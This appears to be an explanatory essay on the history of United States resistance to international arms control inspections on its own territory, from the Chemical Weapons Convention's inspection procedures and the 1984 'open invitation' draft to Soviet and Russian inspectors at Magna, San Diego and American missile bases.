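# United States resistance to international inspections on its own territory

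## How international inspections work and how they become binding in the United States

Arms control inspections are visits by foreign or international officials to check whether a state is keeping a treaty. The United States has pressed other countries to accept them since the 1940s, and its own record as a host is mixed. In July 1988, American inspectors began monitoring the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and a Soviet team of 22 flew to Utah to monitor the gates of a rocket motor plant, according to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, provided for both inspections. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, and INF monitoring ended at both on May 31, 2001, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring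 under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

In October 1998, Congress passed the statute that carries the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law. One section, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, provides that the President "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" on determining that the inspection may threaten national security. The government thus reserved the right to turn away chemists from an international body in The Hague. At the time, it was still letting officers from its main rival, first the Soviet Union and then Russia, live beside a defense plant in Utah, an arrangement that lasted almost thirteen years.

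### What an inspector asks for

A hypothetical ink factory in Ohio uses 40 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a solvent that is a short chemical step from mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals relevant to their production. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. Schedule 2, which includes thiodiglycol, falls between them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) conducts the inspections.

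The process starts with the declaration, a state's formal report of the sites, materials or activities that a treaty covers. *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention in Accordance with Article VI*, a part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, sets the thresholds for Schedule 2. The state must declare any site that handles more than one tonne a year of a chemical in the ink factory's category. The company reports its address, the building where it uses the chemical, what it uses it for, and how much it used last year and expects to need next year. The US government passes this on to the OPCW. Above ten tonnes, the site is also open to routine inspection, a scheduled or quota-based visit to a declared site to check the declaration. The factory uses 40 tonnes, so it is open to these visits, while a workshop that used five would have to be declared but would not be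 routinely inspected.

The OPCW chooses an unpredictable date, gives 48 hours' notice, stays for up to 96 hours and comes at most twice a year. *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, a set of rules from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the American procedure. The company has four hours to say whether it consents, and if it does not, BIS seeks a warrant. BIS officials lead the visit and escort the inspectors throughout.

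After a briefing of no more than three hours, the inspectors follow the chemical through the plant, looking at the delivery area, the feed lines, the outside of the reaction vessels, the control equipment and the waste treatment. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for companies from the UK National Authority (UKNA), also lists first-aid rooms, fire stations and security offices as stops. The UKNA, the British government office that hosts these visits, advises firms to expect questions about air filtration and the medicines they keep on site. The guide gives no reason for this, but a large stock of nerve-agent antidotes at an ink factory, for example, would raise questions about what the factory makes.

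Much of the work is bookkeeping. The inspectors draw up what chemists call a mass balance:

opening stock + purchases − use − sales − waste = closing stock

If the factory started the year with 5 tonnes, bought 42, put 40 into ink, sold none and lost 1 as waste, the warehouse should hold 6. If the inspectors find only 4, they will ask for invoices, delivery notes and production logs that might show where the other 2 tonnes went. They may also ask for samples, which site staff take while the inspectors watch, to test for scheduled chemicals that the company did not declare. If missing records make the calculation impossible, the inspectors can record an "uncertainty" in their report. UKNA says this is very rare and signals to every other member that the host country may be breaking the treaty.

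### What the host may withhold

The factory has secrets that don't concern the OPCW, such as its ink recipes and a small contract for a naval coating. Managed access protects them through negotiated limits on what inspectors see at a site, such as restricted rooms. The rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, but they also apply on routine visits when inspectors want to see other parts of a site that has no agreement of its own with the OPCW. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, limit a chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present, let inspectors choose only a certain share of the buildings to inspect, or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector.

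A host that uses any of these measures must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion or question at hand, for example by lifting part of the shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. UKNA tells companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions. Under American rules, a company may not reveal technology covered by the arms export regulations (the naval coating might well count) unless the government authorizes it. Under the BIS rules, the leader of the American escort team decides whether a request to see a given room or record is reasonable.

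Suppose another government believes the company is making mustard gas in a rented warehouse across town. The warehouse is undeclared, so routine inspectors have no reason to go there. But a treaty member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not. Under Article IX of the Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the accused state must permit the inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

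The host country receives notice of a challenge inspection 12 hours before the team lands. It may dispute where the boundary of the inspected area should run, and it need not let the team inside until 108 hours (four and a half days) after the team arrives in the country. While they wait, the inspectors film vehicles leaving the area and take air and soil samples along the boundary. Under the American rules, set out in BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the inspection itself may last 84 hours.

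Once inside, the inspectors are again subject to managed access. The host must give them the greatest degree of access it can, taking into account its constitutional duties on property and searches, and it may take the measures it needs to protect national security. This gives the host considerable room to limit what inspectors see, although the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using it to conceal a violation. Managed access differs from the refusal power in the 1998 statute because Article IX contains no right to refuse the visit altogether. Nobody knows how a real challenge inspection would go. According to UKNA, no member has ever requested one, though Britain and some others have held practice inspections.

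### Who sends the inspectors

Inspections can be carried out by officials of the other treaty state, which is called party-on-party inspection, or by an international body. The inspectors who arrived in Utah were Soviet officials who reported to Moscow, while the visitors to the ink factory would be international civil servants. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of inspection. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not building them, whereas Washington and Moscow organized the inspections of each other's missiles themselves.

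Inspections between treaty parties depend on reciprocity. FAS notes in *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* that nearly all rights under the INF Treaty were mutual, so how the Americans treated Soviet inspectors in Utah affected American inspectors at Votkinsk. The number of sites open to inspection, however, favored Washington. On the first day of inspections, the treaty opened 126 Soviet sites and only 26 in the United States and Western Europe (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

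Reciprocity is harder to see when an international body carries out the inspections. The OPCW picks the plants for routine visits, and a challenge inspection team may not include nationals of the accusing or the accused state. An American official who is difficult with inspectors in Ohio does not make the work harder for American inspectors elsewhere. Some reciprocity remains. Tucker (2001), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, asked why the United States had accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons but had never requested a challenge inspection there. One of his guesses was that it feared Iran would request one in return.

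*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties made between 1959 and 2015. Under bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases, and institutional inspectors do the work in only 4.9%. Under multilateral treaties, institutional inspectors do the work in 47.4% of cases. (An institutional inspectorate may be a new organization that the treaty creates, like the OPCW, or an existing one that takes on the job.) The paper's explanation is mostly practical. Two states can manage to inspect each other, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, which makes 18,528 possible pairs. The paper adds that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

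These figures come from a two-day research event and count mechanisms, so a right that no state has ever used presumably weighs as much as the roughly 3,000 checks that the IAEA carries out each year. They also do not show why the United States was willing to host Soviet inspectors, which is the most important question for the American case. Its major bilateral inspection agreements were with Moscow, so its willingness could reflect distrust of international bodies or simply the value of what it got in exchange.

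### From signature to the factory gate

A treaty passes through several hands before an inspector can stand in an American factory, and each of them can add a limit.

The executive branch signs a treaty first, as President George H. W. Bush's administration did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. To ratify it, the President then needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block a treaty when all 100 are present. A minority of that size can demand conditions in exchange for its votes, and these are usually written into the resolution of ratification, in which the Senate gives its consent. The conditions can bind the President. They may specify how the government must interpret a clause, or require a certification or a report to Congress. The Senate consented to the Convention in April 1997.

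From then on the United States had a duty to the other members to accept inspections, but the ink factory had no legal duty yet. Congress first had to pass implementing legislation, the domestic statute that makes a treaty's duties binding on private persons and companies. As an ordinary law, it needs only a simple majority in each chamber, including the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties. The 1998 act authorized the government to require declarations and access from private companies, as the Federal Register (1999) sets out, and made it unlawful to willfully obstruct an inspection. It also contains the President's refusal power and two further exemptions, on samples and on the number of plants that must declare. Tucker reports that the Clinton administration had accepted the legislation as part of a deal with Senate leaders to get the treaty ratified. Bargaining over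 the Senate's consent to a treaty can therefore also shape the implementing law, which in this case passed more than a year later.

The next stage is regulation. An executive order of June 1999 delegated powers under the act to the Commerce Department, whose rules set out what companies must declare and what they can expect. Limits on inspections can be added at this stage with much less publicity than at earlier ones. For example, the Convention provides for permanent monitoring instruments at Schedule 1 facilities, but the department's rules state that such monitoring "is not anticipated" at the facilities they cover. The final stage is the inspection itself, during which the leader of the escort team decides case by case whether inspectors may open a particular door or filing cabinet.

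Limits on inspections become easier to add at each later stage. A Senate condition or a statute requires a majority of legislators, a regulation requires one agency, and a refusal on site requires one official. The later limits are also the easiest to drop, since an agency can tell its escorts to allow more access, while the President's power to refuse inspections stays in the U.S. Code until Congress repeals it.

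### What counts as resistance

A government can reject an inspection regime, as the United States did in 2001 with the draft protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. It can join a regime but narrow its obligations through exemptions, as the United States did in the 1998 act. It can also delay compliance. Tucker records that the United States submitted its declaration of chemical industry sites in May 2000, three years late, and that inspectors could not make routine visits to American chemical companies until then. Finally, it can obstruct inspectors on site by keeping them away from what they came to check.

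Obstruction is the hardest of these to define, because the treaty entitles every host to hide some things. The Convention allows a company to cover a computer screen and then show inspectors by other means that the room is harmless. It also allows a company to insist on a warrant. Restrictions become obstruction when they prevent inspectors from establishing what they were sent to establish. Tucker thought American officials had reached that point by 2001. He wrote that they drew the boundaries of plant sites so tightly that inspectors could not verify the absence of banned chemicals. The officials accepted that verifying this was a proper aim of an inspection, but replied that it did not entitle inspectors to roam the whole site without first naming a specific ambiguity to clear up.

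## 1946 to 1991: American demands for inspection anywhere, and the retreat from them

American officials objected in 2001 to inspectors roaming a whole plant site, but their government had once demanded inspection almost anywhere. The demand goes back to June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities and send inspectors to look for hidden ones. On paper, this would have opened American territory further than any later proposal, because the authority would have taken over American plants too. But the timing favored the United States, which would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. Inspectors could have been searching Soviet territory while the United States still had the world's only nuclear weapons. The Soviet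 Union wanted the weapons banned first, and the plan failed.

President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955 would have required less of both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union would have exchanged plans of their military installations and photographed each other's territory from the air, so no inspector would have entered an American building. Soviet leaders rejected it as a spying scheme.

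By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert, since each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed inspectors. A few visits to the sites of unexplained tremors would presumably have burdened the United States little. Washington had by then treated inspection as a test of Soviet seriousness for seventeen years, and none of these proposals had brought a Soviet inspector to an American site.

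### The "open invitation" of April 1984

The idea of inspection anywhere came up again in the talks on chemical weapons at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the talks for a United Nations research institute, reports that the two sides had agreed in 1979 that a treaty should allow on-site inspections on request, but the Soviet bloc held that the requested state could refuse. In 1982 Moscow accepted regular inspections to confirm that states were destroying their stockpiles, and in February 1984 it agreed that these could be continuous. But it had not offered any mandatory inspections of undeclared sites.

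On April 18, 1984, Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a complete American draft treaty, which became document CD/500. His speech appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984). Bush argued that chemical munitions look like ordinary munitions and that the plants producing them look like ordinary chemical plants. Inspectors could watch a country destroy what it had declared, but they also needed to know it had declared everything. He therefore proposed an "open invitation", under which each member would open "all of its military or government-owned or government-controlled facilities" to international inspectors at short notice. He conceded that every government has secrets and that openness would have drawbacks, which he said the United States was willing to accept.

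Under Article X of the draft, a member could ask at any time for an inspection of another member's government sites. The host would get 48 hours' notice and could not refuse. Article XI covered all facilities, including private ones, but allowed the host to refuse. People came to describe the American position as "anytime, anywhere, without the right of refusal", which applied Article X's ban on refusal to all the facilities covered by Article XI.

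Even under Article X, a request first had to get through a five-member Fact-Finding Panel, made up of the United States, the Soviet Union, one other Western country, one other socialist country and one neutral or non-aligned country. An American outline that the Conference on Disarmament circulated in February 1983 already contained such a panel. If members voted with their blocs, the neutral or non-aligned country would decide whether inspectors were sent. Washington could not have refused a Soviet request to see an Army depot, but it could have hoped that the panel would block the request. Bernauer reports that most Western governments joined the socialist and non-aligned groups in opposing the panel, and that some critics doubted it was compatible with inspection on demand.

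The draft also limited what would happen after an inspection. The United States offered to let an international team into its facilities, but insisted that no treaty body should vote on whether a member was complying. Most Western and socialist countries shared the view that each state should judge compliance for itself.

The proposal was still far more intrusive than anything the superpowers had tried. Smithson, in *Still Rudderless*, a 1999 essay on the chemical treaty, calls it revolutionary and says it shocked other governments. Until then, arms control had relied on satellites and other national intelligence, and the superpowers had not carried out even routine inspections of each other. The Soviet delegate, Viktor Issraelyan, replied to Bush that Moscow would study the draft, and accused Washington and London of using verification to hold up a nuclear test ban. By July, according to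 The Press' *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes* (1984), the American ambassador, Louis Fields, was complaining that Moscow had rejected the American ideas without offering its own.

### Which factories the draft covered

Moscow's main objection was that a rule for government facilities would cover every factory in a socialist state but exempt most American firms, which were private. A 1984 Soviet pamphlet, now in the Marxists Internet Archive, made this argument and added that reporters had raised the same point with the State Department on April 19, the day after Bush spoke.

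The objection was correct. Under the 1984 draft, the United States could have refused to let inspectors into the hypothetical ink factory in Ohio because a private company owns it. The Soviet Union would have had to admit them to an identical factory, since the state would have owned it. Bernauer traces the difference to the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The drafters made inspection compulsory only at government, military and other sites where they thought a search would be reasonable.

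In April 1986 the United States amended the draft, in document CD/685, to avoid discriminating against countries with little or no private chemical industry. The amendment extended the draft's compulsory inspections to any facility, private or public, that supplied goods or services to a government. If the ink factory sells its naval coating to the US Navy, that small contract alone would have brought the plant under Article X, while a competitor selling only to commercial printers would have stayed outside it.

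| Site | April 1984 draft | After the April 1986 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| US Army depot | Host cannot refuse | Host cannot refuse |
| Private American plant with a government contract | Host can refuse | Host cannot refuse |
| Private American plant with no government customers | Host can refuse | Host can refuse |
| Soviet state-owned plant | Host cannot refuse | Host cannot refuse |

The amendment narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In 1989 the Soviet Union was still complaining that Washington had not said precisely which facilities it meant. The Soviets wanted the rule to cover all private installations, including any that American multinationals owned in other countries. Any rule that exempted private property to satisfy the Fourth Amendment would have weighed more heavily on a country where the state owned the factories, so the imbalance doesn't prove that the drafters were trying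 to gain an advantage.

### Whether Washington expected a refusal

Some observers argued that Washington had asked for these inspections because it expected Moscow to refuse. The Pacific Tribune (1986), a Canadian communist newspaper, reported that William Epstein, a disarmament specialist at a United Nations training institute, wrote in July 1984 that it had been clear in advance that the Soviet Union would reject them.

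A Soviet refusal would have been useful to an administration that wanted new chemical weapons. Bush told the conference that the United States was taking steps to prepare for producing modern chemical weapons in case there was no ban. In 1986 the Association of the United States Army, which lobbies for the Army, argued against American restraint in *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser*, partly on the grounds that Moscow had never responded seriously to the 1984 draft. But American sources told The Press that the Soviets might be stalling for fear that progress on the draft would help President Reagan's re-election campaign. If so, their refusal is weak evidence of whether the terms were acceptable.

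Officials' own accounts do not describe a bluff. Bush said in Geneva that he was saddened to hear people call the draft a political move, although he would have said so whatever his motives. ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), part of a collection of diplomats' oral histories, includes a more revealing account from an American who worked on the missile treaty. His team kept looking for ways to cheat under its own proposal. Each time it closed one loophole it found another, and the inspection rights it wanted kept growing. Colonel Bob Linhard, who handled the treaty at the National Security Council, called this the "Fruit Loops problem", after the breakfast cereal, presumably because the proposal would by then have let the Soviets inspect a cereal factory. A team working this way could end up making demands that no government would accept, even if it never intended them to be refused.

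Distrust of the Soviets probably made this easier. Henry Allen Holmes, who led the American side in the chemical talks, told ADST that he and his colleagues were "a bunch of Cold War warriors" who neither liked nor trusted their counterparts. Soviet cooperation later surprised him. People with this outlook would expect a refusal without necessarily wanting one. The Fourth Amendment exemption also suggests that someone in Washington had imagined inspectors arriving at an American company. Drafters who were certain that the treaty would never exist had less reason to worry about searches under it, though a cautious government lawyer might have insisted on the exemption anyway.

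### What changed when Moscow accepted

The Soviet Union came to accept compulsory inspection over 1986 and 1987, which tested American intentions better than official statements did. In September 1986 it joined Western governments in an agreement that allowed on-site inspections of military maneuvers in Europe, as Smithson notes. The United States first reduced its demands in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. Its negotiators had proposed on-site inspections and "a permanent presence" at key installations in March 1987, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact*, but Washington cut back these demands in August.

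According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, the official explanation was that the treaty itself had changed. An earlier version would have let each side keep 100 warheads, so inspectors would have had to count missiles as they left the factories. Under a complete ban, the factories would have to be dismantled, and any missile that turned up would be a violation. A spokesperson denied that Washington had "softened or backed off". Time reported that the Soviet spokesman, Gennadi Gerasimov, thought it had and welcomed the change.

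The official explanation is partly convincing, since a total ban is easier to check than a limit. But it is incomplete, because a total ban still leaves the problem of hidden missiles, which was the reason for wanting to inspect undeclared sites. The treaty signed in December 1987 allowed inspections only at listed sites and at the plant gates in Votkinsk and Utah. By then the two governments had partly exchanged roles. Documents published in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show that the Soviet side made most of that year's proposals for still more intrusive inspections.

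The talks also produced the best evidence that some of the American offers were sincere. The treaty would ban the medium-range SS-20 but not the intercontinental SS-25, which closely resembled it. American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors at SS-25 plants after all, and the Soviets asked in return to inspect American cruise missile plants, as the Los Angeles Times' *Accord Believed Near on Missile Plant Inspection* describes. On November 24, in the last minutes of a negotiating session, the Soviets accepted an American offer to open two plants in exchange for access to comparable Soviet ones. "They thought we were just bluffing," a senior American official says in the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987). The official had an interest in looking tough, but the United States later hosted Soviet inspectors. It had offered access to particular plants in exchange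 for something it wanted to see, and the consequences of that are much easier to estimate than those of opening any site a foreign government might name.

In the second half of 1987, Moscow agreed in the chemical weapons talks to compulsory challenge inspections at all facilities, with some reservations. A treaty member could now be expected to request entry to a nuclear weapons plant, a military command center or a base whose very existence was secret, and the host could hardly claim that nothing was there.

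Britain had already proposed in 1986 that, in exceptional cases, the host could offer an alternative to full access, such as letting inspectors see part of a site or take samples around its edge. Washington did not support this and preferred what it called managed access, in which the host could point out sensitive equipment and propose how to conduct the inspection, while the inspectors decided whether the proposals were adequate. The two ideas differed on what should happen when host and inspectors disagreed. Bernauer lists the United States among the countries that wanted the inspection to go ahead with full access in that case. In 1989, Washington was already looking for ways to protect its secrets but had not formally given up the principle of 1984.

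The United States dropped its demand for "any time, anywhere" inspections in 1991, according to Spring (1996), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: A Bad Deal for America*, a paper for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from the conservative Heritage Foundation. On May 13 of that year Bush, now President, also announced that the United States would accept a complete ban even if some other countries kept their weapons. Spring writes that the two concessions sped up the talks. Managed access replaced the earlier demand. Spring opposed the treaty and dates the completion of its text to September 1991, a year too early, so his paper is better evidence of the retreat than of its exact timing. He also describes managed access as a British proposal, whereas Bernauer, writing at the end of 1989, attributes the term to the Americans and the idea of alternatives to full access to the British.

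American demands grew while Moscow was refusing them, as the 1986 amendment shows, and shrank after Moscow accepted. A deliberate bluff would explain this pattern, but so would officials who meant what they said and had never had to work out the consequences. The second explanation fits the evidence better because it also accounts for the Fruit Loops problem and for the plants that Washington agreed to open in November 1987. However, the drafters of 1984 had thought about private property from the start. They seem to have left the risk of exposing the government's own secrets for later, and they took that risk seriously only when foreign inspectors were likely to arrive. The Soviet Union was also close to collapse by 1991, which made searching it less valuable, so fear of inspectors at home may not have been the only reason for the retreat.

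## Since 1988: Soviet and Russian inspectors at American sites

The United States began hosting Soviet inspectors at a short list of named sites in 1988, three years before it gave up its demand for inspection "any time, anywhere". In early July, 70 inspectors took up positions at six sites in four Western states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The sites were a General Dynamics factory in San Diego, the rocket motor plant at Magna, Utah, and four military sites, including the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

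The INF Treaty had come into force a month earlier, after the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. The inspectors first had to check what they found against what the United States had declared. An American officer told the Los Angeles Times that their job was "basically to count and record" (*Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities*). Soviet teams made 31 inspections at 21 American sites in this first round, according to FAS, though some of these sites were probably bases in Western Europe. Soviet inspectors also watched the United States destroy its medium-range missiles, including the last Pershing II in May 1991. Each side could make 20 surprise visits a year to listed sites for the first three years and 15 a year for the next five, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The treaty allowed ten a year after that.

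### The gate at Magna

The United States in particular had insisted on permanent monitoring of missile plants, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. Monitoring Votkinsk would help it tell the permitted SS-25 from the banned SS-20, but no American plant posed the same problem. The United States opened Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna "for reasons of reciprocity", according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The plant had stopped making rocket motors for the Pershing II in June 1987, a year before the inspectors arrived, but it still made other rocket motors. Soviet and then Russian officers checked for Pershing II motors there for almost thirteen years.

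The inspectors could not enter the Hercules plant. Hercules and the On-Site Inspection Agency, a new Pentagon body, put a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the plant's 185 acres. The inspectors walked the fence at random times and watched the exits around the clock. Between 400 and 500 vehicles came and went each week, and the inspectors could monitor every one that left.

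Most of those vehicles were too small to hold the first stage of a Pershing II. The United States had to declare any that were large enough and send them along a specially built road to the Soviet inspection area. There, FAS explains, inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether the cargo was more than 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter, the dimensions of that stage. In December 1989 the two governments lowered the length threshold to 3.25 meters. Measuring cargo outside the fence reveals very little about how a company makes solid rocket fuel. Inspectors in anti-static suits also examined rocket motors that had left the plant. The Soviets could have installed the kind of X-ray machine that the Americans used on railcars at Votkinsk, but FAS notes that they chose not to.

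The inspectors lived in West Jordan, a small town about eight miles away, in a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. According to FAS, the American government had the complex built and the Soviet Union paid for it, as the treaty required. Local clubs and businesses invited the inspectors to speak, and the inspectors' team chief decided which invitations to accept. American escorts drove the inspectors to every event, and the inspectors were not allowed to visit private homes.

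Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their colleagues at Magna, and the two American colonels who took turns commanding the Votkinsk team frequently flew to Utah to hear about it firsthand. The two teams moved into their permanent housing within about two weeks of each other. FAS describes one serious dispute from the first three years, over the installation and first use of the American X-ray machine at Votkinsk.

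### Four hours' notice in San Diego

Unlike at Magna, the inspectors went inside General Dynamics' Plant 19 in San Diego. The plant covered 1.6 million square feet and housed production lines for two of the company's divisions. The inspectors had to confirm that it no longer made ground-launched cruise missiles, which the treaty banned. Sea-launched cruise missiles remained legal, and the company was still building them at another site in the city.

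*Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment*, a Los Angeles Times report, describes how the company adapted. George Roos, the vice president for human resources, signed up for Russian lessons, took a course on the treaty and wrote a plan for the visits. At 3:30 a.m. on July 3, 1988, the Pentagon telephoned to say that inspectors would arrive in four hours. The company was entitled to no more notice than that, while the government got 24 hours. Employees opened a cluster of trailers in the parking lot, where the ten inspectors and their American escorts would eat and sleep. About 100 Soviets, officials and employees took part in each inspection, which could last more than 32 hours.

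Inside, the inspectors split into two or three teams and searched the plant with tape measures, clipboards and scales. They could look only at objects of the right size and shape to belong to a banned missile. Under the treaty, General Dynamics could refuse a request to open a shipping box. An American would then take two photographs with a Soviet-owned instant camera, and these went into the final report, giving Moscow a record of the refusal.

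Roos had worried that the inspections "could be real bad news if improperly handled", and decided it was safest to treat the Soviets as distinguished guests. They got swordfish, San Diego Zoo T-shirts and American newspapers, but the company refused their request for vodka. Production continued during the second and third visits, and the Pentagon reimbursed the company afterward.

### Explosions, warheads and overflights

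The INF Treaty was the first of several agreements that brought Soviet or Russian officials to American sites. In August 1988 Soviet scientists went to Nevada to measure the yield of an American nuclear explosion. A 1974 treaty had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the Senate had not approved it, and the Reagan administration considered seismographs too imprecise to show whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit. The administration preferred to run a cable down a hole near the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists can calculate the yield from how fast this happens. The two countries tried the method together in Nevada on August 17 and at a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan on September 14. A 1990 protocol gave each country the right to take such measurements at the other's larger tests. It also let the host use devices that kept the visitors'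 equipment from picking up signals about the weapon's design. The United States carried out its last test in September 1992, so the right was soon of little use.

At a meeting in Wyoming in September 1989, the two governments agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons stockpiles and to visit each other's chemical sites, civilian as well as military. Visits began in 1990, and a second stage with more detailed data and inspections followed in 1994. American officials doubted that the Russian figures were complete, so the exchange did not establish how much the Soviet Union had produced. Russian officials also visited American pharmaceutical plants in the 1990s under a separate arrangement on biological weapons.

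The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), in force from 1994 to 2009, opened each country's long-range missile and bomber bases to the other's inspectors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* counts 28 short-notice inspections a year under START I, compared with 18 under its successor, New START, which came into force in February 2011. But ten of the 18 each combined two kinds of visit that START I had kept separate.

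On those ten visits, Russian inspectors at an American missile or submarine base chose one missile and counted its warheads. Each warhead sits inside a re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects it on its way back through the atmosphere. The United States could cover the re-entry vehicles as long as the inspectors could still count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The other eight visits were to sites with only non-deployed systems, such as missiles in storage.

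Both sides used these rights heavily. Each carried out all 18 of its inspections in the first year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, and the United States also showed the Russians its B-2A stealth bomber and demonstrated that the B-1B could no longer carry nuclear weapons. *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*, a Federation of American Scientists article, counts 328 inspections up to the halt in 2020, including four that year. The other 324 equal nine years of 18 inspections by each country, so both seem to have used their full quota in each of those years. That would mean Russian teams inspected American bases more than 160 times.

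From 2018 Moscow complained that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently disabled 56 missile tubes on submarines and converted 41 B-52 bombers to non-nuclear use. Washington replied that its methods met the requirements of New START. The treaty also banned both sides from converting missile defense silos to hold long-range missiles, or the reverse. The Arms Control Association explains that this ban left the Russians with no reason or right to inspect the silos that held American interceptors.

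The Open Skies Treaty, which revived Eisenhower's 1955 idea, allowed the widest view. From 2002 its members could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph it. The host could put an area off limits only for reasons of flight safety. It received 72 hours' notice of a team's arrival, saw the flight plan a day ahead and put its own officers on board. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimeters, enough to tell a tank from a truck. In August 2017 a Russian air force jet flew low over the Capitol and the Pentagon on one of these missions.

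| Agreement | Years of inspections | Limit on visits to the United States | What visitors could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF, plant gate | 1988–2001 | Continuous, up to 30 inspectors | Cargo leaving one rocket motor plant |
| INF, short notice | 1988–2001 | 20 a year, later 15, then 10 (including American bases in Europe) | Medium-range missiles at listed sites |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 28 short-notice inspections a year | Long-range missiles, bombers and warheads |
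| Open Skies | 2002–2020 | 42 flights a year | Anything visible from the air |
| New START | 2011–2020 | 18 a year | Long-range missiles, bombers and warheads |

### Escorts and the fear of spies

The Pentagon set up the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to run American inspections abroad and escort foreign inspectors in the United States. Its first director, General Roland Lajoie, told the press in Utah that escorts would be with the Soviets "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". The agency became part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 1998.

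Security precautions began well before an inspector reached a site. At Magna, every employee and senior manager received training on the treaty and on security. When the Soviets flew in a prefabricated monitoring building, American officials inspected it at the airport before letting it near the plant. Inspectors on short-notice visits flew to their destinations on American military aircraft, and the escorts who met them in San Diego came from both intelligence and defense agencies. The agency also advised military sites and contractors on which equipment to cover or move before a visit.

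Surprise visits left less time for this. The Soviets did not say where they were going until they landed at Travis Air Force Base in California, according to Deseret News' *Soviet team pays Dugway a surprise visit* (1990). In November 1990 they chose Dugway, where the Army tests defenses against chemical and biological weapons. They came to check that a cruise missile range there was still closed, and the treaty gave them no right to inspect anything else.

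Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah predicted in 1988 that the Soviet inspectors would be trained intelligence agents, while the United States would send hired technicians. He was right about the technicians, since a contractor, Hughes, supplied up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk. He worried most about the other defense companies near Magna, because the Soviets could travel up to 31 miles from their housing. This was sensible, because an intelligence officer could learn little from measuring trucks and might have learned more from talking to the many rocket engineers in town. Yet the United States later relaxed the limit and let the inspectors visit national parks across Utah with an escort.

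There seems to be no public record of a secret lost at Magna. When the last Russians were leaving in 2001, Hatch told Deseret News, in *Work done*, that the monitoring had shown that "the ultimate measure of any treaty is verification", and the newspaper reported no complaint from him about spies. This doesn't prove that no secret was lost, because a theft might have gone unnoticed and counterintelligence services rarely publish their failures. But serious damage would probably have left some trace over thirteen years, especially in a state whose senator had been looking out for it.

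The best-known official claim of harm concerns the Open Skies treaty. In May 2020, when the Trump administration announced that it would leave the treaty, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia appeared to be using photographs from treaty flights to help target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. He did not publish evidence. Defenders of the treaty answered that Russia could already buy commercial satellite pictures of similar quality, so it would have gained little from the flights.

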